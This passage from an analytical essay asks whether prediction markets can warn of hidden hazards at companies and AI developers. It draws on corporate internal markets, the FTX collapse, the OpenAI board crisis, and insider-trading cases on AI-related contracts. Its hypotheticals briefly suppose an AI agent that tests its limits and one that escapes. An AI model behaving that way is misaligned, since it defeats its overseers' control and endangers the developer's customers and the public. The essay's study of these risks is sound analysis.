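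*Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) found that Google employees who sat within a few feet of each other made strongly correlated trades. A hundred traders in a few rooms may therefore hold far fewer than a hundred independent opinions.

Ford's markets on new car features did worst. Traders bet on whether a focus group would like a feature, such as a built-in vacuum cleaner, and the market maker started every price at 0.50. Features with mixed support among the staff kept trading at middling prices, but the focus groups liked almost none of them. Prices stayed especially close to 0.50 during the first 25 trades, though the starting price does not explain the whole error. A contract on a rare incident that opened at 0.03 might similarly stay near 0.03, even if one or two traders had better information.

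Prices in Koch's prediction market showed almost no bias. But its staff were betting on things like oil prices and elections, which they did not control and would not be blamed for.

### What managers did with the prices

Managers sometimes acted on the trading. Google failed for six quarters in a row to hire a senior executive for a new project, and its traders had bet heavily against success. One of the company's leaders told a staff meeting that he was "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company". Management changed its plans for the role and filled it the next quarter. Ford decided against a vacuum cleaner and a bicycle carrier partly because of trading in its features market.

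Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior management shut down or restricted a market after it had forecast problems with a project. One of those projects became a debacle that they could not name but expect most readers would recognise. Berg reports that a schedule market at Microsoft was stopped before its closing date. He explains that all participants can see the price, so staff may learn that a project is late before management has a plan. He adds that good project managers see the schedule as something they control and dislike having it forecast for them, and that if a project is already late, nobody has time to work out what to do with the market's results.

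Disclosure law gives executives another reason to avoid a bad forecast. A price showing that an important project is about to fail could count as inside information. The company might then have to restrict employees' share trading or tell shareholders early. Google ran no markets on the targets that mattered most to its share price, such as advertising revenue. A listed company whose staff put the chance of a serious safety incident at 40% would face the same problem, and a court might also later ask who had seen the price.

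Many markets ended for more mundane reasons. Hewlett-Packard's market seems to have stopped when its collaboration with academics ended. Google's first market, Prophit, closed in 2011 after the company failed to get regulatory clearance for a public version and most of the team had moved on. Yagudin and colleagues are much more confident that companies abandon these markets than about why.

Dan Schwarz, who built Google's second market, Gleangen, in 2020, writes in Asterisk that he offered forecasts to the teams that decide how many computers and how much power and land Google's data centres need. A forecast that is too high can waste hundreds of millions of dollars. Gleangen did not lack traders, as about 15,000 employees had placed bets by late 2022. By Schwarz's account, most of the managers accepted that Gleangen would be more accurate, but they needed a forecast that hundreds of people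 could inspect, adjust and take responsibility for, and Google did not reward them for accuracy alone.

Schwarz also ran a contest on large language models, which began six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. Its questions covered Google's own progress, although executives would have been most interested in Microsoft and OpenAI. Schwarz concluded that forecasts about competitors are much easier to use because they don't embarrass anyone at the company. Forecasts of a company's own safety failures would be harder to use for the same reason, since they would embarrass many people there.

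### Internal markets on defects and safety

A few internal markets forecast product defects, which are closer to safety than schedules are. At Cisco, which makes network equipment, engineers bet on how many defects they would find in a chip design that month. The actual number fell in the range that the market had favoured for the previous three weeks, according to a newspaper report quoted by Inkling Markets (2007), a seller of market software. Microsoft ran one market on the number of bugs in a product and another on a quality measure, compared with twelve on schedules. In such cases engineers already know that defects exist and are counting them, but a safety incident often comes from a defect that nobody has counted.

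Schwarz came closest to a safety market at Waymo, the self-driving car company, before he built Gleangen. Waymo's engineers measured safety using real driving, simulations and statistical models. Different parts of the company had different data and defined the measures differently. Schwarz was working on a measure of the chance of a collision during a particular manoeuvre, and engineers disagreed widely about which projects would reduce that chance. He built a prototype market where they could bet on the team's safety measures, and showed the forecasts to every senior manager who would meet him.

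One vice-president said that the forecasts would help spread the measures across the company, when his division wanted to restrict such information. No manager backed the project, and Schwarz left Waymo within a year of joining. The proposed contracts would have tracked gradual changes in a statistic. It would have been harder to win support for a market on whether one of the cars would injure someone by June.

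Anthropic, the AI developer, has also set up an internal market. Keri Warr, a member of its technical staff, announced it at a conference in the summer of 2024 and said it had a "focus on decision-makers". That November, Schwarz wrote that it was too early to know whether the forecasts would help steer the company.

### Why a delay is easier to forecast than an accident

Signs that a software project is late appear gradually. One programmer's component slips by a week, a tester finds more bugs than planned, and the people waiting for the product notice that they have nothing to install. Each can roughly estimate the delivery date, and averaging many estimates cancels out some of the errors. But only a few people may notice a hazard. Suppose the AI developer had run a market with 60 traders holding $50 each, and only the engineer knew about the faulty seal. Her colleagues, who thought the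 system was safe, would willingly sell to her, and they would have $2,950 to her $50.

An internal market might do better with a hazard when several people each know part of it. One engineer may know that the seal is faulty, another that the agent has been testing its limits, and a third that someone has turned off an alarm. Each may find their own piece not alarming enough to report but might still buy a few shares, and together their trades could move the price noticeably. Waymo's scattered safety data would have suited a market for this reason. But the evidence that markets can combine private knowledge is weak. Yagudin and colleagues cite a review of experiments which found that markets absorb public information much better than private.

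Secrecy makes the problem worse. Google left some targets out of its market because too few employees could know about them, and Strumpf notes that markets have done badly when traders cannot get essential information, as with the decisions of a secretive committee. A company has good reasons to restrict knowledge of its security flaws to a small team, but doing so removes most of the informed traders. At Google, knowledgeable colleagues outside a project corrected the optimism of those close to it, but nobody outside the team would know enough about a secret hazard to do the same.

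Traders also get much less practice at predicting accidents than at predicting missed deadlines. Google advised its teams to set targets that they would meet 65% of the time. At that rate, about 13 of the 38 deadline markets that Cowgill and Zitzewitz analysed would have ended in failure. If a serious incident had a 2% chance of happening in each period, 38 markets covering one period each would on average produce fewer than one, and a trader who underestimated the risk could keep winning for years.

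Betting on failure can also give an employee a reason to cause it. Strumpf points out that sabotaging a project is far easier than making it succeed, and a careless or malicious employee can cause a safety incident in an afternoon. An honest engineer who buys shares, however, loses her money if the rising price prompts her managers to repair the seal and no incident happens.

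## The collapse of FTX and the dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive

The crises at FTX and OpenAI gave observers much less time than a software delay, which staff can usually see coming for weeks and bet on. In November 2022 FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, went from business as usual to bankruptcy in nine days. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on a Friday and reinstated him the following Tuesday night. In both crises, prices responded to news within hours but gave no visible warning beforehand.

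FTX's customers lost money because of the company's finances, and OpenAI's crisis was a fight over who should run the company, so neither was a safety incident in the strict sense. Both still resemble a hidden hazard at an AI developer in one important way, because a few insiders knew something that everyone else learned suddenly.

### A 2% forecast for FTX

FTX held money and cryptocurrency for over a million customers, and investors valued it at $32 billion in January 2022, according to *FTX Collapse* (2022). The best-known forecast of its failure comes from Metaculus, a site where people submit probabilities and earn points for accuracy instead of trading. *Will FTX default on an obligation to hand over their users' assets* (2021), whose title continues "on request by the end of 2022", opened on 24 May 2021 and drew 39 forecasters. Their final combined forecast was 2%, with a range of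 1 to 5%. People discussing the collapse afterwards often quoted a lower figure, about 1.3%.

The question stopped taking forecasts on 22 March 2022, more than seven months before the crisis. *A 'crypto credit crisis'* (Locke, 2022) describes how the collapse of the Terra cryptocurrency system in May set off forced selling across the industry. In June, the lender Celsius stopped customer withdrawals. Forecasters could not respond to either event or to anything that happened in November. Metaculus recorded the answer as Yes on 14 November.

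The early closing date also limits what the forecast can show about blame. After the collapse, Astral Codex Ten argued for "scandal markets", contracts on whether a public figure will turn out to have done something disgraceful. A price of 1% before the scandal would show that associates who say they could not have known are right, while a price of 66% would show that they ignored the warning signs. The 2% forecast supports FTX's associates only up to March 2022 and has no bearing on what they should have suspected in October.

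Some outsiders were more worried than the forecasters. One recalled on a public forum that in November 2021 he had put the yearly risk of customers losing money at 10%, and lowered it to 5% the following March. He was thinking of hackers and bad investments, not fraud.

### Whether 2% was too low

The collapse of FTX does not by itself show that the forecasters were wrong. If they give each of fifty companies a 2% chance of collapse and those probabilities are correct, on average one of the fifty will still collapse. In hindsight, the forecast for that company will seem absurdly low.

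One failure is still some evidence against a low forecast. A default is ten times as likely when the true chance is 20% as when it is 2%, so someone who had considered 2% fifty times as plausible as 20% should consider it only five times as plausible after FTX's default. This overstates the evidence against the forecast if the person picked FTX out of many companies because it had failed, since a search for failures will always turn up a few low forecasts, however good the forecasters are.

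A fair test needs a group of similar forecasts chosen before anyone knows the results. If 100 independent questions are each given a 2% chance of resolving Yes, about two should do so. If those forecasts were accurate, six or more would resolve Yes less than 2% of the time, so that result would be good evidence that the forecasts were too low.

Metaculus also ran the question *Will Binance default on an obligation to hand over their users' assets*, which ended at 5% with 51 forecasters, and the same question about Coinbase, which ended at 3% with 72. If the three exchanges' fates were independent, the three forecasts imply a chance of about 10% that at least one would default, so one default is mildly surprising at most. The forecasters rated FTX the safest of the three, which looks bad in hindsight, but the ranges around their forecasts overlap.

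Both sister questions resolved as "Ambiguous", as did a fourth question, Metaculus' *Will Polymarket default on an obligation to hand over their users' USDC* (2021). The fourth stood at 45%, but it also covered the possibility that Polymarket would resolve one of its markets wrongly. Because three of the four questions have no usable answer, the series cannot be used to test calibration.

The forecast would also look careless if forecasters had overlooked strong evidence of FTX's weakness that was already public in March 2022. But even a reasonable forecast of 2% would have been useless as a warning, because it gave customers no reason to withdraw their money. Customers who compared the three exchanges would have had a slight reason to move their money to FTX.

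### From the leaked balance sheet to bankruptcy

FTX issued a token called FTT, which gave holders lower trading fees. FTX had no publicly traded shares, and the token would be worth little if the exchange failed, so the token's price was the closest substitute for a share price. Much of the FTT belonged to Alameda Research, a trading firm that FTX's chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, had also founded.

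On 2 November the news site CoinDesk published details of Alameda's leaked balance sheet. According to Blockworks' *FTX began to unravel one year ago today*, Alameda's $14.6 billion in total assets included $3.66 billion of FTT and another $2.16 billion of FTT used as collateral. Alameda therefore depended heavily on a token issued by its sister company, FTX.

The table shows the token's price alongside the public events. The dates come mainly from CoinDesk's *The Epic Collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Exchange* (2022), and the prices for 6 and 7 November come from Lim's *What is FTT's Market Cap and Token Price after FTX's collapse?* The first price, roughly $26 before the leak, is an estimate based on Fortune (2022), which put the token at $1.29 on 1 December, down 95% in 30 days.

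| Date | Public event | Price of FTT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 November | None | roughly $26 |
| 2 November | CoinDesk publishes the balance sheet | no daily figure |
| 6 November | Binance, a rival exchange, says it will sell its FTT; Alameda offers to buy it at $22 a token | $24.01 |
| 7 November | Withdrawals from FTX accelerate | $22.27 |
| 8 November | FTX halts withdrawals; Binance signs a provisional agreement to buy it | falls about 76% in a day |

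The cryptocurrency analytics firm Nansen (2022) reports the fall on 8 November. Most of it came after FTX and Binance announced their deal, according to Timelines' *Timeline of FTX collapse*. Binance abandoned the deal on 9 November. The Bahamian regulator's *Affidavit of Christina R. Rolle* (2022) reproduces a Bloomberg report from that day, which said Bankman-Fried had told investors that FTX was short by up to $8 billion. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

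For a contract on whether FTX would hand over its customers' assets, the first public report was the halt to withdrawals on 8 November. The day before, the token had fallen by 7%, which is not unusual for a cryptocurrency. Trading volume was a much clearer sign, as Lim reports that it jumped from $0.1 billion a day or less to over $1.6 billion on 7 November. An alarm set on volume would have given customers about a day to withdraw their money. The news gave earlier warning than the price, since CoinDesk had reported on the balance sheet on 2 November and Binance had announced its sale on 6 November.

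The price was also a poor signal because FTX and Alameda could influence it. According to *FTX Collapse*, they and related companies held the vast majority of the tokens, and only a small part of the supply was in circulation. An accountant told Fortune (2022) that the two companies could essentially manipulate supply, demand and therefore the price. The troubled company's own offer of $22 a token probably helped to keep the price steady just above that level on 7 November.

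### Prediction markets during the FTX crisis

Traders wrote at least one of the main contracts only after the crisis had begun. Orrery's archive page *Will Binance pull out of their FTX deal?* reproduces the Polymarket contract's rule, which quotes a tweet of 8 November by Binance's chief executive. The contract drew only $26,500 in its lifetime. The same pattern had appeared in June with the contract on Celsius's bankruptcy, which, according to the data site Struct, quotes the company's announcement that it had frozen withdrawals.

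Once the Binance contract existed, its price moved quickly. CoinDesk's *First Mover Asia* (2022) reported that early on 9 November traders put the chance that Binance would pull out at 45%. The Block's *Bettors doubting big time that Binance, FTX deal will close* (2022) reported that the chance of a completed deal fell from 47% to 22% in the two hours before 10:40 that morning in New York. Binance confirmed its withdrawal later that day, some hours after the price had moved. But Fortune (2022) notes that there had already been rumours and news reports that Binance was ready to back out, and traders may have read them.

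A second Polymarket contract let traders bet on whether FTX would become insolvent by the end of the year. Orrery's *Will FTX become insolvent by EOY?* reproduces its rule, under which the contract paid out if most users were unable to withdraw the main cryptocurrencies for seven full days, or if credible news reports agreed that FTX was insolvent. This rule could have worked well for an early warning because traders did not have to wait for a court or an audit. The contract drew only $190,100 over its lifetime, compared with the $1.6 billion of FTT that changed hands on 7 November alone.

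On 5 October, a month before the crisis, a user of the play-money prediction market Manifold opened a contract on criminal proceedings over FTX. Astral Codex Ten congratulated the contract's creator. Opening the contract was itself a sign of suspicion, but an outsider would have had to notice it among thousands of others.

Traders now have a contract, open before any crisis, that pays if Binance, Coinbase, Bybit, OKX or Kraken becomes insolvent or files for bankruptcy by the end of 2026. Struct's *Major CEX insolvent in 2026?* shows 330 traders and a volume of $131,278. In May 2026 Yes traded at about 9 cents, and several of the trades Struct listed were for less than $40. If the five exchanges carry equal and independent risks, 9 cents implies a little under 2% each, almost the same as the old forecast for FTX. Customers who saw the price jump would learn that one of the five might be in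 trouble, but not which one.

### The day OpenAI dismissed its chief executive

When the FTX crisis came, there was no open forecast on whether the company would return its customers' assets. In OpenAI's case, a Manifold user had opened a contract in September 2023 on Altman's future at the company. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 12/4/23* (2023) reports its price history. The price held steady through October and the first half of November. On Friday 17 November the board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" and dismissed him, and the price collapsed that day.

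The chart in the column instead showed a gradual decline from October to late November. The columnist compared it with the chart on Manifold's site and concluded that a bug had caused the difference. A reader who saw only the faulty chart could have believed that traders sensed the dismissal weeks ahead. Anyone claiming to have found an early warning should therefore check the record of individual trades.

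The steady price is weak evidence that nobody knew, since people who knew may not have traded. It does show that an open contract does not guarantee early warning. Two crises are too few to estimate how often markets miss such events, so a test on 208 unscheduled events is stronger evidence.

### Betting on his return

Polymarket users created contracts about the dismissal over the weekend, and by Sunday eight of the contracts held more than $250,000 in total, according to CoinDesk's *OpenAI CEO Drama Makes a Market for Blockchain Betters*. The largest was on whether Altman would be back as chief executive by the end of the year. Its price swung that Sunday when Bloomberg reported that the board had appointed Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming company Twitch, and Yes ended at 10 cents.

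The price of Yes on Polymarket's contract about Sam Altman stood at 55 cents within 24 hours. CoinDesk's *Polymarket Traders Betting on Sam Altman's Fate Have Become Bipolar* reports that on Monday it fell as low as 18 cents by midday, climbed to about 50 cents in the afternoon, and moved again in the evening when Bloomberg reported intensive talks about reuniting the company. By then, most employees were demanding that directors resign. Traders had bet $210,579 on the contract.

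On Kalshi, a contract on Altman becoming OpenAI's next chief executive traded near 60 cents on Monday evening and Tuesday morning. It rose as high as 88 cents on Tuesday afternoon and closed at 76, hours before OpenAI announced his return. These prices come from a promotional article by Kalshi, which does not give trading volumes. A price of 60 cents implies a 40% chance that he would not return, and the closing price implies a 24% chance, so the prices do not support Kalshi's claim that its traders considered his return a foregone conclusion.

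These contracts did help people follow the crisis. By Monday night, prices on both platforms implied that Altman was slightly more likely than not to return, even though the board had already named a successor and newspapers were carrying several conflicting stories. The contracts were less reliable on timing. A much more thinly traded Polymarket contract gave Shear a 68% chance of being chief executive at the end of the week, but Altman had the job back by Tuesday night.

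That weekend, people worried about safety wanted to know why the board had acted. According to CoinDesk, Axios reported on a leaked memo that ruled out the company's safety practices as a cause. Reuters later linked the dismissal to a breakthrough in a model called Q*. Traders on Manifold thought that the model existed but was not a breakthrough and had played no part in the dismissal.

Manifold's biggest market on the board's reasons for dismissing Altman attracted 1.7 million units of play money. It was almost impossible to interpret at first because users could add their own answers, and many of these overlapped, such as dishonesty and manipulation. Eventually most of the leading answers gave the same explanation, that the board thought Altman had manipulated its members to remove a director, Helen Toner. Astral Codex Ten recommends a short list of mutually exclusive answers, but concedes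 that the true explanation might then fall under "Other". A market on the cause of a safety incident would have the same problem, because the people writing the answers would not yet know what had happened.

### Who could have traded beforehand

Four directors are known to have taken part in the decision to dismiss Altman: Toner, Tasha McCauley, Ilya Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo. Many employees and investors said they felt blindsided. The directors had little to gain by trading on the plan. In late 2022 Astral Codex Ten valued 200 units of Manifold's currency at about $2, so even a profit of 10,000 units would have been worth only about $100. A sudden fall in the price could also have tipped off Altman and given him time to organise resistance. A director whose trade was discovered would have risked her seat, her reputation and probably a lawsuit. A real-money market would have offered a larger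 profit, but trading there would still have risked exposing the plan. Staff at AI companies have traded on secrets that would have done less harm if exposed.

Insiders at FTX had much more time. Adam Yedidia, a software engineer there, testified that Bankman-Fried had admitted to him in June 2022 that the company was not "bulletproof". Blockworks reports that Bankman-Fried confirmed using the word but disputed the context. But those at the top had a strong incentive to keep the price of FTT up, because selling it would have reduced the value of the tokens on Alameda's balance sheet and brought the collapse closer. Alameda's chief executive, Caroline Ellison, who had inside knowledge, publicly offered to buy tokens at $22 to try to push the price up, when a fall would have served as a warning.

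For outsiders who doubted FTX, withdrawing their money was also a better option than betting. A few people who had been following the balance sheet did so days before the halt. Most customers elsewhere reacted later. *Stablecoin Integration and Stress Transmission Through Crypto-Asset Service Providers* (2026) finds that small customers of Austrian cryptocurrency firms withdrew mainly after 8 November. An early withdrawal protects the customer without moving the price of any contract, so prediction market prices may not reflect the doubts of people who act on them in this way. The same would happen if a worried customer of an AI developer disconnected the developer's software.

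## Insiders who traded on AI organisations

OpenAI's directors had good reasons not to bet on their plan to dismiss Sam Altman. Other secrets at AI organisations are less dangerous to trade on, and people appear to have traded on several, including a public statement, product launches and a list of popular searches. Although none of these was a safety incident, the cases give some idea of whether staff will bet on what they know, how the price moves when they do, and what happens to them afterwards.

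### The leaked statement on extinction risk

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Ten days earlier, a Manifold user called Quinesweeper, who knew the statement was coming, had opened a deadline ladder, which is a set of contracts on one event with different deadlines. The three contracts were on whether another well-recognised letter or statement on AI risk would appear by the end of May, June or July. Manifold Markets, the company behind the site, later interviewed some of the traders and published an account.

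The May contract opened at 50%, like all Manifold contracts at the time, and traders without inside knowledge quickly pushed the price down to 10%. On the first day, the only person who bought Yes was Firstuserhere, a user who worked on AI. His orders of about $3 in play money made the price spike, and each time other traders pushed it back down. Quinesweeper began buying on 21 May. Some users suspected that he had inside knowledge, while others feared that he would buy a lot of Yes and then resolve his own contract to Yes whatever happened. Manifold's staff promised to correct any false resolution.

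The Center privately asked Quinesweeper to delete the market. He sold his Yes shares, and on 23 May he asked Manifold whether it would delete a market at an organisation's request. Manifold answered that it had no policy of deleting markets to protect secrets. Quinesweeper then took the market off the public list, hid some comments and changed his user name, which had been his real name. Other users found this strange and shared links to the market, so it attracted more attention.

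Also on 23 May, a user called Hyperion, who had seen the letter's text, signatories and release date, told two other users about it. All three bought Yes heavily. Firstuserhere had only suspected that a letter existed, and had told other traders that he had no inside information. When he saw former colleagues buying, he asked them privately, and they confirmed the letter and its date, after which he stopped commenting but kept buying.

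A few of the informed traders agreed not to buy above 55%, so that they could keep buying cheap shares without giving themselves away. Some also flooded the comments with jokes, and other users came to believe that the price was high only because of the joke. The price settled around 50%. It stood at 59% on the morning of 30 May, when the writer Katja Grace bought Yes until it reached 92%. She had signed the statement and had heard when it would appear, but she told Manifold that she waited until she saw it online before betting, so the jump to 92% gave no advance warning.

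Outsiders had at most about a week's notice, counting from the heavy buying of 23 May. Manifold claims that several people without inside knowledge worked out one to two weeks ahead that a statement was coming, but the contracts had existed for only ten days. Manifold also explains that its larger markets tend to drift towards 50% when nobody knows what is going on, so a newcomer could not have told from the price whether a secret had partly leaked or traders were generally confused.

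Comparing prices across the May, June and July deadlines was more useful than looking at any single price. Jack, one of Manifold's most successful forecasters, was 95% sure that somebody had inside information. He noticed that Firstuserhere was buying the June and July contracts up to 90%, but the May contract only up to 30 or 40% until the last couple of days. He concluded that the statement was coming but its date was uncertain, so he bought Yes on June and July and No on May. He was right about the statement but wrong about the date, and lost a sizeable amount of play money. He later judged that the June and July contracts had been priced reasonably and the May contract too low.

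According to Manifold, none of the traders claimed to be warning the public. The group that stopped at 55% wanted a larger profit, though such a thin market offered little. Firstuserhere said he had spread his bets over the three deadlines to learn how to divide a budget. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, objected that an early leak might have reached journalists before the Center had a press release ready, and that rushing the statement would have weakened it.

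The statement was easier to trade on than most hazards. Like a military raid, it had a planned date that insiders knew. Many people also had to see the text to sign it, and it was meant to be made public.

### Bets before OpenAI's launches

Early in 2026, Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, told staff that the company had fired an employee for using its confidential information on outside prediction markets such as Polymarket. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes the WIRED report that made her message public. OpenAI has not named the employee or described the trades, so outsiders cannot check whether the trades moved a price.

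Polymarket's trades appear on a public ledger under pseudonyms. According to Gizmodo, the data firm Unusual Whales searched the ledger and flagged 77 positions on OpenAI in 60 accounts as suspicious, including bets on the release dates of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026) describes two examples. Thirteen new accounts staked over $309,000 in the hours before OpenAI unveiled its web browser. After Altman's dismissal in November 2023, a new account bet on his return, made more than $16,000 and then went inactive.

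These patterns do not prove that any of the account holders worked at OpenAI. A search that starts from known launches will turn up lucky gamblers as well as insiders. Newspapers were reporting on Altman's possible return throughout the crisis, so whoever won the $16,000 may have relied on those reports. The thirteen accounts are more suspicious because they were all new and made the same bet at once. But even if insiders owned all of them, the bets gave only a few hours' warning of the announcement. In a safety incident, that might give a customer time to disconnect the developer's software but do little else.

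Insiders can also make much more money betting on launches than on incidents. One Polymarket contract on the release date of Google's Gemini 3.0 attracted $4 million from 3,192 traders, according to Struct. That is about 21 times the lifetime volume of the contract on FTX's insolvency.

### The Google engineer and the most searched people of 2025

The best-documented case concerns Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer living in Switzerland. In May 2026 American prosecutors charged him with using confidential search data to win about $1.2 million on Polymarket, where he allegedly bet on Google's annual Year in Search list under the name AlphaRaccoon. The allegations have not yet been tested at trial.

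According to CryptoPotato's *Google Engineer Accused of Turning Secret Search Data Into a $1.2M Polymarket*, Spagnuolo looked at the internal rankings on 15 October 2025 and bet the next day that the rapper Kendrick Lamar would be the most searched person of the year and that Pope Leo XIV would not. On 27 November he looked again, saw that the singer d4vd had overtaken Lamar, and bet on d4vd about three hours later. By the time Google published the list on 4 December, Spagnuolo had traded in at least 23 markets and, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, risked $2,754,092.

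An outsider who had copied Spagnuolo's trades in October would have backed the wrong singer. His data was accurate, but the ranking was still changing. Inside knowledge of a hazard can also be accurate and then go out of date.

His trades would also have given little warning that the singer d4vd would top the list. Scannell (2026), in *NY federal prosecutors charge Google engineer with making roughly $1.2 million*, reports that he bet $613,000 that Pope Leo would not come first and just over $500,000 that Donald Trump would not. In her example of his bets on d4vd, he staked $381.12 on the singer appearing among the most searched people and $5 on him coming first, at a price barely above zero. If a share had cost a tenth of a cent, $5 would have bought 5,000 shares and returned $5,000. So the bet based on the most surprising information was also one of the smallest, and anyone watching d4vd's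 price for a warning would have seen almost no change when he bought, seven days before the announcement.

Prosecutors allege that he moved his winnings through several accounts, currency-swapping services and a privacy service, but the FBI traced the payments to him, according to AP's *Google employee charged with using confidential search data* (2026). Polymarket said it had cooperated with the authorities. He is charged with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering, which carry a combined maximum of 50 years in prison. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal agency that oversees event contracts, also sued him, seeking his profits, penalties and a trading ban (CFTC (2026)). In September 2026 his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the criminal charges, arguing that he was just gambling (Slashdot, *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He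 Was Just Gambling* (2026)).

Google said Spagnuolo had used a tool that carried a "Google Confidential" banner and was available to all its employees. Tens of thousands of people could therefore have placed the same bets, far more than would usually know about a serious security flaw.

### Do insider trades improve the warning?

Astral Codex Ten argues that insider trading helps people who only read the price. This is true only if the trades move the price and other people keep trading. The Manifold group deliberately kept its trades from moving the price much, and Spagnuolo had no reason to draw attention to his.

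The second condition is doubtful because insiders make their money from everyone else. Suppose Ben sells shares that pay $1 if Company X has a breach, and he puts the chance of a breach at 5%. If his buyers know as little as he does, he breaks even on average at 5 cents a share. Now suppose that 10 of every 100 shares go to people who know that a breach has happened and will come out in time. Ben has to pay out on those 10 and, on average, on 4.5 of the other 90, so he must charge 14.5 cents to break even. Many buyers without inside knowledge will leave at that price, so insiders make up a larger share of those who remain, and Ben has to charge still more. He may eventually stop selling, which leaves the next insider with nobody to trade with. An automated market maker would keep offering prices, but whoever funds it would take the losses.

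Ben's higher price carries some information, because it reflects the risk that his customers know something. But it can also cause false alarms. If he raises every price because he has heard about the cases at OpenAI and Google, a regulator will see the implied probability of a breach rise at companies where nothing has happened.

Employers object instead that staff who trade on confidential information break a promise. The company may respond by telling fewer people what is going on, and at an AI developer, the people cut off might include engineers who would otherwise have recognised a hazard. A reader who commented on Manifold Markets' account argued that someone who agrees to an embargo and then trades is behaving unethically, while someone who hears the secret from a friend may be free to trade but should consider the harm to the friend.

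### What the rules allow

Platforms, employers and the American authorities have acted against insiders. AP reports Polymarket's current rule, and CryptoPotato reports Kalshi's. Sun Media's *Google工程師靠內部數據狂賺120萬美元 預測市場爆發內線交易危機* (2026), a Chinese-language news report, describes Kalshi's newer measures.

| | What it forbids or requires | Action taken |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | No trading by users who might hold confidential information or could influence the outcome | Helped the authorities in the Google case |
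| Kalshi | No trading by people with direct influence over the event; traders in some sensitive markets must disclose where they work; a channel for tips | Fined three political candidates who bet on their own races and banned them for five years |
| CFTC | No trading on confidential information misused in breach of a duty | Sued Spagnuolo and the soldier accused of betting on the Maduro raid |
| OpenAI | No use of confidential information for personal gain, including in prediction markets | Dismissed one employee |
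| Google | No use of confidential information to place bets | Put Spagnuolo on leave |

Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026) argues that the authorities could use the CFTC's theory in the Google case against anyone who trades event contracts on misused corporate secrets, even from abroad. FindKnowDo's *CFTC Sues Engineer for Misappropriation of Data to Trade Event Contracts* notes that the ban on insider trading had mattered little in commodities markets until recently.

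A federal court in New York gave the theory some support on 26 October 2026, when it refused to dismiss the case against the soldier, Gannon Ken Van Dyke. The judge held that the Commodity Exchange Act, the main American law on such trading, covers the misuse of confidential information (Legal 500's *Court Allows First Prediction Market Insider Trading Prosecution To Proceed* (2026)). She did not decide whether his contracts were "swaps", the type of financial contract on which the commodities fraud charge depends.

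An event contract counts as a swap only if it concerns something with a potential financial, economic or commercial consequence. Van Dyke argues that a military raid is not inherently economic. The government replies that investors in Venezuelan debt or oil could use such contracts to protect themselves, according to Steptoe's *Are Geopolitical Event Contracts "Swaps"?* (2026). In November another New York judge ruled that sports contracts on the platform Novig are not swaps, as The Block's *New York federal judge denies Novig's injunction bid* (2026) reports. A contract on a security breach at an AI developer would probably qualify more easily than one on a football match, because customers and insurers lose money in a breach.

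Prosecutors would still have to show that the trader breached a duty, such as the one an employee owes after signing a confidentiality agreement. An outside security researcher who finds the same flaw as an employee, or a victim who recognises the attacker, may owe no such duty. Polymarket's rule is wider because it excludes anyone who might possess confidential information, whatever their duties. American law is stricter with government staff. One count against Van Dyke is based on a provision that bars federal employees from trading on non-public information they obtained through their jobs, and that provision would presumably apply to a government scientist who tests AI models.

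If everyone obeyed these rules, the market could give warning of a secret incident only through trades by outsiders who inferred it, such as customers who noticed a service behaving oddly.

### Causing, delaying or hiding the outcome

Both platforms exclude people who can influence an event because a bet would give them a reason to influence it. *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen, 2007) is a theoretical paper about employees who trade on results they can also affect. At an AI developer, such an employee could make money by causing an incident or by hiding one.

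An engineer who buys 100,000 Yes shares in an incident at her company for 5 cents each spends $5,000 and receives $100,000 if an incident becomes public before the deadline. She could therefore make $95,000 by sabotaging a system or leaving a fault alone. Markets on rare events are especially dangerous because the low price lets her buy a large stake for little money.

Profiting from hiding an incident takes more money but less wrongdoing. In the earlier example, a developer's security team finds traces of an escaped agent on 17 March. Suppose a manager who controls the announcement then buys 100,000 No shares, at 90 cents each, in a contract that expires on 31 March. If the news comes out on 31 March, she loses $90,000. If it comes out on 1 April, she makes $10,000. The one-day delay is worth $100,000 to her, and she can easily justify it by asking for another legal review. The Center for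 AI Safety published its statement on 30 May, so anyone there who could have postponed it by two days could have decided the result of Manifold's May contract.

Insiders who hide incidents are a worse problem for early warning than insiders who cause them. An engineer who plans to cause an incident raises the price when she buys Yes, which gives a real warning, although the contract itself encouraged the crime. A manager who hides an incident and buys No lowers the price after the harm has happened, so the regulator sees a reassuring price when it most needs a warning.

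There are several replies. The engineer would need sellers willing to risk $95,000 against her $5,000, and few contracts on incidents have attracted that much money. She could be prosecuted for the damage as well as the trade. At a listed company the temptation already exists, since anyone who can cause an incident can buy put options first. These replies are weaker for a privately owned AI developer, where a prediction contract might be the first easy way to bet on a failure. They also weaken as the market grows, although a larger market would otherwise give a better warning.

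Barring people from trading on outcomes they can influence would remove the temptation to manipulate those outcomes. This works reasonably well for elections because candidates are easy to identify. Inside a company, the people who can prevent or delay an incident are mostly the same people who know about it, so the ban would also exclude the engineers with the best information.

### Trading compared with whistleblowing

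An engineer who wants to warn people about a hazard can also report it. She can say which seal is faulty and who should repair it, which an outsider can't learn from a price, and somebody can check her claim.

A whistleblower wants the right people to listen as soon as possible, whereas a trader wants everyone to stay ignorant until she has finished buying. If she holds Yes shares, she then wants publicity before the market's deadline, so she has a motive to call a journalist. If she holds No shares, she has a motive to discourage colleagues from calling one.

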